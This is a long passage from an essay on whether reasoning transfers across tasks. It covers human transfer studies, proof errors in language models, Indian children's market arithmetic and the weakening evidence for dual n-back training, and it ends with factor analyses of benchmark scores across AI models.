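The three dimensions of content apply to a model, as do field of knowledge and modality. Purpose probably does too, since a model trained on exam questions may do worse when the same problem comes up during other work. The social setting could matter when several models work together. But a text model has no physical surroundings, and waiting a week doesn't change it unless someone trains it further. The nearest equivalent to a delay is further training on other material, or a lot of unrelated text between the lesson and the problem.

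Physical setting and time are important dimensions of transfer distance for people. When Catrambone and Holyoak added half an hour and an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the tumour problem, unprompted transfer disappeared, even though the difference in subject was unchanged. A person and a model who take the same test may therefore face different transfer distances.

### Proof errors that models can recognise

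By this coding, ProofGrid requires only modest unprompted transfer, since the model does not need to remember the rules or discover that they are relevant. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models released from late 2024 onwards and found that even the best often wrote proofs containing faulty steps that they rejected when shown the same steps alone. For example, a model might conclude A from "if A then B" and B in the middle of a long proof, but correctly label that inference invalid when it is the only one in the question.

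This looks like a failure of near transfer, because the rule, the notation and the subject stay the same and only the surrounding task changes. It also resembles what happened with the students who remembered the general's story but did not use it, except that the model has just been told to apply the rules.

Alternatively, the models may know when a rule applies but lose track in long proofs, as people make slips in long calculations. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's own results partly support this. Using a checking program that ignores small departures from the notation and finds the first serious error, they found that many leading models planned proofs well but carried them out unreliably. If losing track is the cause, errors should become more common as the number of active assumptions grows, and less common when the model checks its work one step at a time. How often a model rejects valid steps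 also matters, because a model that rejects nearly everything would appear to recognise its own errors without understanding them.

High scores in mathematics did not guarantee success on these proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, reportedly scored 99.5% on that year's AIME, an American school mathematics competition. On one of the harder proof-writing tasks it scored 6%, while o3, which had done slightly worse on the AIME, scored 22%. Other models did much better on easier proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% on one task. The AIME checks only final answers, so part of o4-mini's drop may come from having to get every step right. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

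### Market arithmetic and school arithmetic

Hints worked on the tumour problem because people already had the knowledge they needed. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, describe a case in which hints did not help. They studied children in India who sold goods in markets, and compared some of them with schoolchildren who had no experience of selling. More than a third of the working children solved one word problem about shopping, compared with 1% of the others.

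In Kolkata, the researchers sent undercover buyers to 201 of the working children. The buyers asked for unusual quantities of two goods, such as 800 grams of potatoes and 1.4 kilograms of onions, and paid with a large note. Between 95% and 98% of the children got each transaction right by their second try, mostly doing the arithmetic in their heads. But only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit when it was presented as a school problem, although most had stayed in school long enough to be taught division.

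The working children could do calculations beyond the transactions they had practised, but they did worse as the problems became less familiar and more complicated. In Delhi, 96% could work out the cost of goods they sold at the usual price, and 88% could do so at a new price, so they had not simply memorised prices. The figure fell to 69% when a second item was added, and to 61% when the goods were also priced in an unfamiliar way, such as by the piece instead of by weight.

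The schoolchildren had the opposite difficulty. In Delhi, 56% of them could do the written division, compared with 15% of the working children. But in a pretend market, the schoolchildren got only about 60% of the transactions right, even with pen and paper and no time limit. Banerjee and colleagues wanted the shopping word problem to be familiar to both groups, so they wrote it as a school-style story about a boy who buys two vegetables and needs to know how much money he has left. Only 1% of the schoolchildren solved it on their first attempt.

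The researchers also tried to rule out other explanations. Paying working children for correct answers made no clear difference, and encouraging them reduced their stress without improving their subtraction. Their accuracy was 2 percentage points lower when the researchers suggested imagining an abstract problem in a familiar setting, and 1 point higher when they suggested rounding the numbers, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Hints about method did not help the schoolchildren either.

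Still, the paper's title overstates its results. The schoolchildren had to do the shopping problem without pen and paper, which they relied on heavily. With pen and paper, they got 96% of a set of hypothetical market transactions right. Holding several results in the head is an auxiliary demand here, so the 1% figure measures memory as well as arithmetic. The groups also differed in schooling and in who had gone to work, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of experience.

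A better comparison used the same numbers with different wording. Working children solved 72% of spoken addition and multiplication problems set in a concrete situation and 64% of abstract ones. Schoolchildren solved 73% of the concrete problems and 78% of the abstract ones. Each group did better with the wording expected to suit it, but the differences were much smaller than in the headline figures. Much of the larger gap probably comes from the methods each group had learned. The working children broke calculations into easier parts, for example finding 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus 43, while many schoolchildren used slow written procedures and even tally marks.

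### The standard people meet

Most of the students in these experiments did not apply a principle to a distant field without a hint, but few people would conclude that they cannot reason in a general way. It would be inconsistent to draw that conclusion about an AI system because it missed a similar connection.

The human results make such a failure weaker evidence, but a success is just as impressive. Suppose a general reasoner makes a distant connection unprompted 22% of the time, the rate calculated earlier for the students, and a system with many narrow skills does so 2% of the time, an invented figure. A success is then 11 times as likely under general reasoning. A failure has probability 0.78 under general reasoning and 0.98 under many narrow skills, a ratio of about 0.8, so a single failure is only slight evidence against general reasoning.

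The 22% is an average over many people who each tried one problem, whereas a benchmark score usually comes from one model trying many problems. The 22% could mean that about a fifth of people notice most distant connections, or that everybody notices about a fifth of them. Testing each person on many problems would not easily settle this, because after the first few they would start looking for a connection. The experiment is much easier to run on models, because a model can start each problem in a new conversation with no memory of the last.

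## Working-memory training: how a finding of far transfer weakened under better controls

In the 2000s the idea of formal discipline returned in a new form. Few psychologists still expected Latin to train the mind, but some hoped to improve reasoning by exercising working memory. This is the ability to hold several pieces of information in mind and work on them, as people do when they add up the prices on a bill. If reasoning about every subject depends on working memory, then improving it should help with all of them, even when people don't notice that one problem resembles another, as the story about the general resembles the tumour problem.

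### The dual n-back task

The best-known training task is dual n-back. A square appears somewhere on a screen for half a second while a voice reads out a letter. The person then has two and a half seconds to decide whether the square's position matches the one *n* steps earlier, and whether the letter does. They press one key for a matching position and another for a matching letter. Here is a short sequence with *n* = 2.

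| Step | Square | Letter | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top left | K | none |
| 2 | bottom centre | T | none |
| 3 | top left | H | position (same as step 1) |
| 4 | middle right | T | letter (same as step 2) |
| 5 | top left | H | both (same as step 3) |

With *n* = 3, the person would compare step 5 with step 2 instead, and nothing would match. The difficulty adapts to the person. *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, 2013) raised *n* by one after any block of trials with accuracy above 90%, and lowered it by one if accuracy fell below 70%.

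Researchers hoped that this training would raise fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. Fluid intelligence is close to general reasoning, although the usual tests of it cover a much narrower range of tasks. Differences in working memory account for about half of the variation between people in fluid intelligence (a correlation of about 0.7). People who do well at dual n-back also tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence.

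But, as Thorndike and Woodworth recognised, a correlation between two abilities doesn't show that training one will improve the other. Redick and colleagues point out that working-memory training should raise fluid intelligence only if it improves the processes the two share, and about half the variation in each is not shared.

### The finding of 2008

Susanne Jaeggi and three colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that the training worked. They recruited 70 students and trained half of them for about half an hour a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, according to Yong's *Single memory training task improves overall problem-solving intelligence* (2008). The other half did no training. Before and after the training period, the students took a test of matrix puzzles, which involve working out which abstract shape completes a grid.

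Both groups improved, but the trained students improved more. Redick and colleagues cite the effect as 0.68 standard deviations, or about 10 points on an IQ scale. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) gives a slightly smaller effect, with training accounting for 7% of the variation in the later scores, or roughly 0.55 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size. Students who trained for longer also seemed to gain more, which Jaeggi and colleagues took as evidence that the training caused the improvement.

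This would be a striking case of far transfer, since remembering squares and letters looks nothing like solving matrix puzzles. The psychologist Robert Sternberg wrote that the results showed that fluid intelligence is trainable "to a significant and meaningful degree". Companies soon put dual n-back into commercial brain-training programs.

However, the 70 students came from four separate experiments, some with only seven or eight people in a group. The students who trained for 8 days took one matrix test, and everyone else took another. On that second test, the 19-day groups had 20 minutes, while the 12-day and 17-day groups had 10. Differences between the groups could therefore reflect the test or the time limit as well as the amount of training. Redick and colleagues also note that transfer to the matrix tests appeared in only two of the four experiments.

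### A second kind of training

The students who did no training were a passive control group. Comparing the trained students with them removes the effect of taking the test twice, which was a problem in Thorndike and Woodworth's experiment with paper shapes. The comparison still includes the effects of visiting a laboratory for weeks, getting used to hard tasks on a computer and expecting to improve. An active control group does other demanding training for the same length of time, so these influences affect both groups.

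Redick and colleagues used both kinds of control group. Twenty-four people completed 20 sessions of dual n-back, 29 completed 20 sessions of visual search, and 20 did no training. In the visual search task, people looked for a letter F among Es and tilted Ts and reported which way it faced. The grid of letters grew as they improved. Earlier studies with more than 500 people had found that skill at visual search is unrelated to working memory, so this training should take as much effort as dual n-back without exercising working memory.

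Comparing three groups helps distinguish between two explanations for improvement. If working-memory training raises intelligence, the dual n-back group should improve most. If any demanding program makes people try harder at the final tests, both trained groups should improve equally, and more than the untrained group.

Neither pattern appeared. Both trained groups improved on their own tasks, and 22 of the 24 people in the dual n-back group reached a higher *n* in the last session than in the first. But none of the 17 tests of other abilities showed a clear benefit from either kind of training. Eight of these tests measured fluid intelligence. Two others measured working memory differently from dual n-back, so the training failed to produce even fairly near transfer.

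The participants' own impressions were different. Ten of 23 people in the dual n-back group said the study had changed how they carried out their daily activities, compared with 5 of 49 in the other two groups. One of the ten reported being better at multitasking, although the three multitasking tests showed no such benefit. Testimonials from customers of brain-training companies are therefore poor evidence that the products work.

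The experiment is less decisive about small effects. Redick and colleagues calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a medium-sized effect, but a simpler calculation is less reassuring. Scores on repeated tests had an average correlation of 0.53. With 24 people in one group and 20 in the other, the estimated difference in improvement on a single test then has a margin of error of

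$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2(1-0.53)\left(\tfrac{1}{24}+\tfrac{1}{20}\right)} \approx 0.58$$

standard deviations in either direction. A real benefit of 0.3 could easily go unnoticed on any one test. Averaging several tests helps, but ruling out small effects takes many more people.

Other experiments with active controls also found no transfer. Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, compared 20 sessions of dual n-back with 20 sessions of tracking moving objects. For at least six months, people remained better at the task they had practised, but neither group improved more than an untrained group on any other test. Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2017), in *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, found no benefit from six weeks of online training compared with either active or passive controls.

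### Raising a score without raising the ability

Better scores on a matrix test would not have shown that training improved reasoning anyway, because people can get better at a test without getting better at reasoning. Suppose someone has ten minutes for matrix puzzles. Each puzzle takes 50 seconds of reasoning and 10 seconds of navigating the unfamiliar grid, so they solve 10. They also solve 10 word analogies in ten minutes, with the same split between reasoning and dealing with the format.

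The table shows two ways this person might improve. In one, they get so used to grids that they no longer need the extra 10 seconds. In the other, their reasoning time drops from 50 seconds to 40 on both kinds of problem.

| Invented example | Matrix puzzles solved | Word analogies solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 |
| Grids become familiar | 12 | 10 |
| Reasoning becomes faster | 12 | 12 |

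The matrix score rises by 20% in both cases, and only the word analogies distinguish them. This is why Redick and colleagues used several tests for most of the abilities they studied and made some of the reasoning tests verbal. Dual n-back involves remembering positions on a screen, which might help people solve matrix puzzles without doing much to improve their reasoning.

The same problem affects claims that the training improves working memory itself. Across 33 studies of n-back training in healthy adults, trained participants improved more than control groups by an average of 0.62 standard deviations on untrained versions of n-back, but by only 0.24 on other working-memory tests and 0.16 on tests of fluid intelligence. If working memory itself had improved, scores on the other working-memory tests should have risen more. Most likely, people learned tricks for doing n-back. The person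 who reached *n* = 10 in Redick and colleagues' experiment reported grouping the items into threes and picturing each letter inside its square.

Researchers can also compare gains across tests. Redick and colleagues reasoned that if training had raised fluid intelligence, people should improve most on the tests most closely related to the ability that all the tests share, which psychologists estimate by factor analysis. In their data, the matrix tests were most closely related to this ability, and tests of how quickly people compare strings of letters or numbers were least related. Equal gains on both kinds of test would have suggested a less specific cause, such as greater effort.

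### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Most of the meta-analyses below report the effect as *g*, which is roughly the trained group's improvement minus the control group's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores before training. A *g* of 0.2 is about 3 points on an IQ scale.

Au and colleagues (2015) pooled 20 studies of n-back training in healthy adults and found an effect size of 0.24 on fluid intelligence. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme reanalysed the data using only the non-verbal reasoning tests and adjusting for differences between groups before training, which reduced the effect to 0.13. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (2016), a larger analysis by Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, covered 145 comparisons from 87 publications and found no convincing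 evidence of far transfer when the control group had also done some training.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of children, adults and older people. In the combined data, working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer), with an effect size of about 0.30. That effect was still 0.24 in comparisons with active controls, but the effect on more distant abilities such as reasoning and language almost disappeared.

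| Analysis | Outcome | All studies | Passive controls | Active controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Au and colleagues, 2015 | Fluid intelligence, n-back only | 0.24 | | |
| Melby-Lervåg and colleagues, 2016 | Non-verbal reasoning, n-back only | | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Sala and colleagues, 2019 | Far transfer, all working-memory training | 0.12 | | 0.03 |

Music and chess lessons showed a similar pattern. For music lessons, Sala and colleagues found an effect of 0.19 on children's other abilities across all studies, and 0.03 in those with active controls. For chess lessons, the figures were 0.13 and 0.05, though only three of the studies had active controls.

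Placebo effects may not be the reason that studies with active controls found smaller benefits from training. If people in passive control groups had less reason to try hard at the final tests, active control groups should have improved more than passive ones. Au and colleagues found that they had not. Instead, the trained groups had improved less in the studies with active controls. When Au and colleagues later looked at experiments that included both kinds of control group, they again found no difference between them. Researchers who use active controls may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain the smaller benefits.

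Studies with active controls can also make training look better than it is. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues noticed that, among the n-back studies with active controls, those with the largest effects all had fewer than 20 people per group. They also noticed that the control group's scores had fallen between the first test and the last in most of these studies. If the trained group's scores stay the same while the control group's drop by 0.3 standard deviations, the calculated effect is 0.3 even though neither group has improved.

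### Studies that nobody published

These averages depend on which studies were published. With 20 people per group, typical in this field, a difference has to be at least about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the real effect is 0.1 and journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will greatly exaggerate it. Bogg and Lasecki (2015), in *Reliable gains?*, concluded that the studies Au and colleagues pooled were far too small to detect effects reliably.

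One way to correct for this is to plot each study's effect, $g_i$, against its standard error, $SE_i$, and fit a line:

$$g_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,SE_i + \text{error}.$$

If less precise studies report larger effects, the line slopes upwards. The intercept $\beta_0$ then estimates the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. Using this and related methods, Sala and colleagues lowered their estimate of far transfer in studies with active controls from 0.03 to 0.01.

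That last step deserves less confidence than the move to active controls. Small studies can find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as closer supervision. Sala and colleagues also had a rule of usually choosing the corrected estimate closest to zero when their test found no sign of a real effect. For adults with active controls, the uncorrected effect was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.17. The corrected effect was −0.01, with a standard error of 0.09, so a small benefit is still possible. The evidence against a gain like the one reported in 2008 is much stronger than the evidence that the gain is exactly zero.

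*Can we enhance working memory?* (Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene, 2024), a later meta-analysis of computerised training in healthy young and middle-aged adults, notes that researchers have had trouble reproducing the early results. Benefits tend to shrink or disappear as the test becomes less similar to the training task. Rodas and colleagues also warn that researchers may report only some of their tests and analyses, which can bias even a published study.

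### Whether training works for some people

Defenders of the training reply that averages hide the people who benefit. *Who benefits from brain training and why?* (Pittalwala, 2022) reports on three randomised trials by Anja Pahor, Aaron Seitz, Jaeggi and colleagues, with nearly 500 participants. People who improved on tasks similar to the one they had practised were also more likely to improve on an abstract reasoning test. Pahor suggests that the others may have learned strategies specific to the training task, while Seitz thinks that some may have lost interest.

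This is a reasonable hypothesis, and the average results don't rule it out. If the average effect in adults is 0.09 standard deviations and half of the trainees get all the benefit, those trainees gain an average of about 0.18 standard deviations, or just under 3 IQ points, which would be a real but small effect.

The experimenters assigned people to training at random, but they could not assign who would improve on untrained memory tasks (near transfer). Someone who slept well before the final session, or who learns new tests quickly, may improve on both the memory task and the reasoning test without one improvement causing the other. It would help to know whether people in the control group who got better at untrained memory tasks also got better at reasoning. If they did, the same link in the trained group would be weak evidence that training had raised intelligence.

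There is also evidence against the idea that near transfer leads to far transfer. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence* (2013), Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues trained people to remember items while doing another task. They improved on similar tasks with different materials, but not on tests of fluid intelligence. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found that studies with larger gains in working memory did not have larger far-transfer effects. Because these results compare whole groups, they make a benefit for some individuals less likely but do not rule it out.

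### The same safeguards for an AI model

Similar problems arise when a developer trains a model on one kind of task and reports that it now reasons better in general. Any further training might teach the model to format its answers as the test requires or to finish before it reaches the length limit. A developer who compared the trained model only with the original would count those improvements as reasoning. An active control would be a second copy of the model, trained for the same amount on tasks that should not improve reasoning, with the same answer format and kind of reward.

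The comparison still needs the original model as a passive control, because models can lose old skills when they learn new ones. Suppose the model trained on reasoning scores 60% before and after training, while the control copy falls from 60% to 55% after its own training. The 5-point difference arises because the control copy got worse, much like the falling scores in some of the n-back studies.

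Two copies of a model start out identical, so researchers do not have to worry that one group was more able before training. But training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, and a single run may turn out unusually well. Testing one trained copy on 10,000 questions measures that copy's performance precisely, but not how much the result would vary if the developer repeated the training from the start. Researchers need several runs of both kinds of training to measure that variation.

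They also need several tests of reasoning that differ in format, such as multiple-choice questions, problems in ordinary prose and puzzles answered by writing a program. If the gain appears in only one format, the model has probably learned the format. As with people, a gain in reasoning should be largest on the tests that depend most on reasoning and small on tests of factual recall. Researchers would have to use the scores of many models to identify those tests, since tests that measure the same ability in people may not do so in language models.

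Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the tests and the planned analysis before collecting the data. It matters because a researcher who runs enough tests will usually get a positive result on at least one by chance. With 17 independent tests and the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{17}$, or about 58%. In the 2008 research, Jaeggi also tested the 19-day group on other abilities. According to Redick and colleagues, trained people improved more than the controls on some of these tests, did worse on one and showed no difference on several others. An AI developer can run dozens of benchmarks, with several prompts for each, and announce only the best results. To preregister the study, the developer would name the benchmarks, prompts, number of attempts and scoring rules before training began.

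Publication bias would be harder to correct afterwards. Fitting a line requires many studies of different sizes, but a large developer may train a model privately many times and report only one successful run. Outsiders cannot estimate what is missing from a single published result, so the developer would have to report every run, including those in which the other scores did not improve.

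## Scores that rise together: does one ability lie behind many tests?

Psychologists have also looked for a shared ability without training anybody, by giving many tests to the same people and comparing the scores. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked different. Researchers have since found this many times. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between human mental tests as about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

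Spearman proposed that people's scores on different tests rise together because every test draws on one general ability, which psychologists call *g*. Benchmark scores also rise together across language models, often more strongly than test scores do across people, which might suggest that models have a general ability too.

### How factor analysis finds a general factor

Factor analysis is a method for explaining many correlations with a few unobserved quantities, called factors. If there is only one factor, person $i$'s score on test $j$ is

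$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the person's general ability, and the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it. $e_{ij}$ covers everything else, such as luck and skills that only this test needs. Suppose the scores and general ability each have a standard deviation of 1, and the $e_{ij}$ terms are unrelated to each other and to $g$. Then the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, $\lambda_j\lambda_k$, and $\lambda_j^2$ is the share of the variation in test $j$ that comes from general ability.

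Nobody can observe $g$, so the analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations. In this invented example, tests A, B, C and D have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

| Invented correlations | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 |
| D | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |

Test A's correlations with C and D are both 1.125 times test B's (0.63/0.56 and 0.54/0.48). Spearman proved that a single general factor produces this constant ratio between columns, and he treated the same pattern in real scores as evidence for the factor.

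### Thomson's reply

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that Spearman's pattern can appear without a general factor. He built ten artificial tests from many small factors, none of them common to all ten tests, and the correlations between the tests still followed the pattern.

To see why, suppose that there are $N$ small, independent abilities that vary equally between people, and that a person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths in the abilities it uses. Test $i$ uses a random share $p_i$ of the abilities, and test $j$ uses a random share $p_j$. On average, the tests use $Np_i$ and $Np_j$ abilities and have $Np_ip_j$ in common. Only the common ones make the two scores rise together, so for large $N$ the correlation is about

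$$r_{ij} \approx \frac{Np_ip_j}{\sqrt{Np_i}\sqrt{Np_j}} = \sqrt{p_ip_j}.$$

If there are 1,000 abilities and each test uses 500 of them at random, any two tests share about 250. The correlation between their scores is then about 250/500, or 0.5, which is about what psychologists find in people.

Since $\sqrt{p_ip_j}$ equals $\sqrt{p_i}$ times $\sqrt{p_j}$, it has the same form as Spearman's product of loadings. Tests that use 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the abilities would reproduce the table above exactly. *Measuring mental capacity*, which compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's, calls the two models "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

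Thomson's model differs somewhat, however, from the explanation that a system has many narrow skills. In the model, two tests that correlate at 0.5 share half their ingredients, and an ingredient used in half of all tests is a fairly general tool, much like the small pieces of rules in Taatgen's model of text editing. Narrow skills, each tied to one kind of task, would overlap much less, so scores on them would rise together only if something else made the skills strong or weak at the same time.

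In people, test scores may correlate because of a common cause, even when the tests don't draw on shared parts of the mind. Willerman and Bailey (1987), in *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, called Thomson's shared-parts theory "probably wrong" because at least some verbal and non-verbal abilities seem to be independent in the brain, even though scores on them correlate. If so, the correlation must come from something other than shared parts. Thorndike and Woodworth had similarly noted that inborn talent for two tasks could produce a correlation between them. In language models, the obvious candidates for a common cause are model size and the amount and quality of training data, which differ from model to model.

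### One factor or several across language models

Researchers apply factor analysis to language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues did this in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), using models released up to early 2023. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and basic text prediction. Ilić and Gignac used a much larger set of models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They expected four separate abilities but found a strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading.

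Later studies mostly find that one factor dominates. The table below includes the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Krakauer used the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation in them.

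| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, with 82% of the variation in total |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 66% |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 | Largest of five factors, with 72% of the variation the tests share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
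| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% |

In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores. The percentages in the table are not strictly comparable, because those for principal components are shares of all the variation, including what is specific to each test, while the thesis uses only the variation that tests have in common. The results also vary with the choice of tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation, but up to three components were larger than random data would produce.

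Some of these models needed a lot of adjustment to fit the data. Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor fitted poorly, so they added the second factor and allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports one general factor, but in one of its analyses the model fitted well only after four rounds of adjustments suggested by the data. Such adjustments make it easier to fit almost any theory, so a model that needs them is weaker evidence for a general factor than one that fits without them.

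The reasoning factor found by Burnell and colleagues also depends heavily on two models, which score 3.58 and 3.11 on it. The next highest model scores 1.04, and most score below zero. The top two account for about 78% of the variation in the factor. Both are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions, so the factor may mostly measure whatever OpenAI did differently with them.

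### What larger models and better training would produce

Suppose that each model has one skill for algebra and an entirely separate one for history, and that larger models are better at both. If size accounts for 64% of the variation in each score and the rest is unrelated, the two scores correlate at 0.64. When all pairs of $k$ tests have the same correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variation is

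$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

Five such skills would therefore produce a first component that accounts for about 71% of the variation. Several figures in the table are close to this, even though no model in the example has an ability that helps with more than one subject.

In real data, size accounts for only part of the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the factor correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so size accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation in the factor. In the thesis, size accounted for 47% of the variation in its largest factor. Removing the effect of size from all 19 tests lowered the average correlation between them from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as in people.

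The common factor that remains after removing the effect of size could still come from training. Ilić and Gignac note that the amount and quality of training data also affect scores, but they could not get this information for enough models. Krakauer instead used release date, a rough stand-in for everything developers have learned over time. Removing a straight-line trend in date lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. A large common factor therefore remains after each of these corrections. It may reflect a shared ability or differences in training that neither size nor date captures.

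Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been weakening as developers build more specialised models. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. But the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer admits is too few to confirm a change. Old benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once most models score near 100%, which can weaken correlations even if models are not becoming more specialised.

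His other evidence for specialisation is that, after he removed the first component from five benchmarks, the 10 correlations between them averaged −0.24 and 7 were negative. Removing the component made that average almost inevitable. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

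Only a few correlations stayed positive, including those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53). They suggest that some abilities are narrower than a general factor but broader than a single benchmark, although this evidence comes from only 19 models.

### A factor describes differences between models

Even a general factor that remained after every correction would not show how any one model works. Three models could have separate procedures for algebra and history, yet the first could score 40% on both subjects, the second 60% and the third 80%. The correlation would be perfect and one factor would account for all the variation, even though nothing inside any of the models is shared between the two subjects.

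A hundred models could all use the same general reasoning process equally well and differ only in which facts they know, with some better on history and others on chemistry. Factor analysis would find factors for history and chemistry but none for reasoning, because it can detect only what varies between models. A general factor is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared process. To learn about the process, researchers have to look inside a model or change something in it.

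*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two rival statistical models, one with a single ability behind all benchmarks and one with a separate ability behind each. The second assumes that the separate abilities are uncorrelated across AI systems. The correlations reported above are strong evidence against that assumption, but AI systems could still have many narrow skills that are correlated, because a company that can afford more training usually improves its system at both algebra and history. Positive correlations are therefore likely under both explanations, and finding them does little to favour either.

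A general factor can still be useful for prediction. In people, *g* helps predict school results and job performance, although psychologists disagree about what causes it. A model's overall score might likewise help predict how it will do on a new benchmark, as long as the benchmark resembles earlier ones and developers keep training models in much the same way.

### Separating the ability from the method

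In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter check on what tests measure. Two tests may correlate because they measure the same ability, or because they share a format that some people are good at. Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring at least two abilities by at least two methods and laying out all the correlations in a table they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

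Here is an invented one for language models.

| Invented correlations | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.35 | | |
| Reasoning, written answers | 0.70 | 0.20 | |
| Knowledge, written answers | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The two reasoning tests correlate well (0.70) despite their different formats, as do the two knowledge tests (0.65). Psychologists call this convergent validity. Tests of different abilities correlate much less, even when they have the same format (0.35 and 0.30), which is called discriminant validity. Format has some effect, since tests of different abilities correlate a little less when their formats also differ (0.20).

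If the correlations for the same ability and the same format were swapped, the tests would mostly be measuring skill at multiple choice and at writing answers. If all six correlations were about 0.7, we would have no reason to call any of the tests a reasoning test in particular.

Ilić and Gignac did not design their study as a matrix of this kind, but their correlations show why one is needed. They classified three tests as measures of fluid reasoning. In one, the model has to identify the most plausible continuation of a short description, and the other two consist of mathematics problems. These three correlated with each other at only 0.45 to 0.62, but the continuation test correlated at 0.95 with a test they classified as reading, in which the model chooses a word to complete a sentence. The scores seem to follow the format and subject more closely than the intended ability. Ilić and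 Gignac describe their reasoning tests as acceptable at best.

By contrast, scores on their knowledge tests of law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous facts correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, which is too high to show that a model's knowledge of health is distinct from its knowledge of law.

The most useful correlation matrix would include tests of both reasoning and factual knowledge in several subjects. If models reason in a general way, their scores on legal reasoning should correlate more with their scores on mathematical reasoning than with their scores on legal facts, even when the test formats differ and after controlling for the models' size and training. Fitting a single common factor to all the benchmarks doesn't test this.

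Benchmark developers rarely attempt anything so demanding, and nearly half of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered no evidence of construct validity. A matrix also needs more than one team's benchmark, because it requires testing the same models on several abilities in several formats.

### Estimating abilities from existing scores

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, completed in 2025 and posted in February 2026, proposes a method that uses existing scores from a public leaderboard of openly available models. The scores cover 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which language models once did worse than the average human rater. The tasks range from detecting sarcasm to working out where objects end up after a series of swaps.

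The method first adjusts each score for guessing and for the limit at 100%. If $x$ is the score and $c$ is the score from pure guessing, the adjusted score is, apart from a rescaling for each task,

$$y = \log\frac{x-c}{1-x}.$$

On a task with two options, where $c$ is 0.5, a score of 75% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.39 and 98% becomes 3.18. The rise from 90% to 98% counts for more than the rise from 75% to 90% because a model usually has to improve a great deal to get rid of its last few errors.

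The next step is to choose the number of factors. The thesis compared the real scores with random data of the same size and kept the factors that were larger than chance would produce, which gave five. It then estimated two sets of equations together:

$$f_k = w_k \log n + u_k, \qquad y_t = \sum_k L_{tk} f_k + e_t.$$

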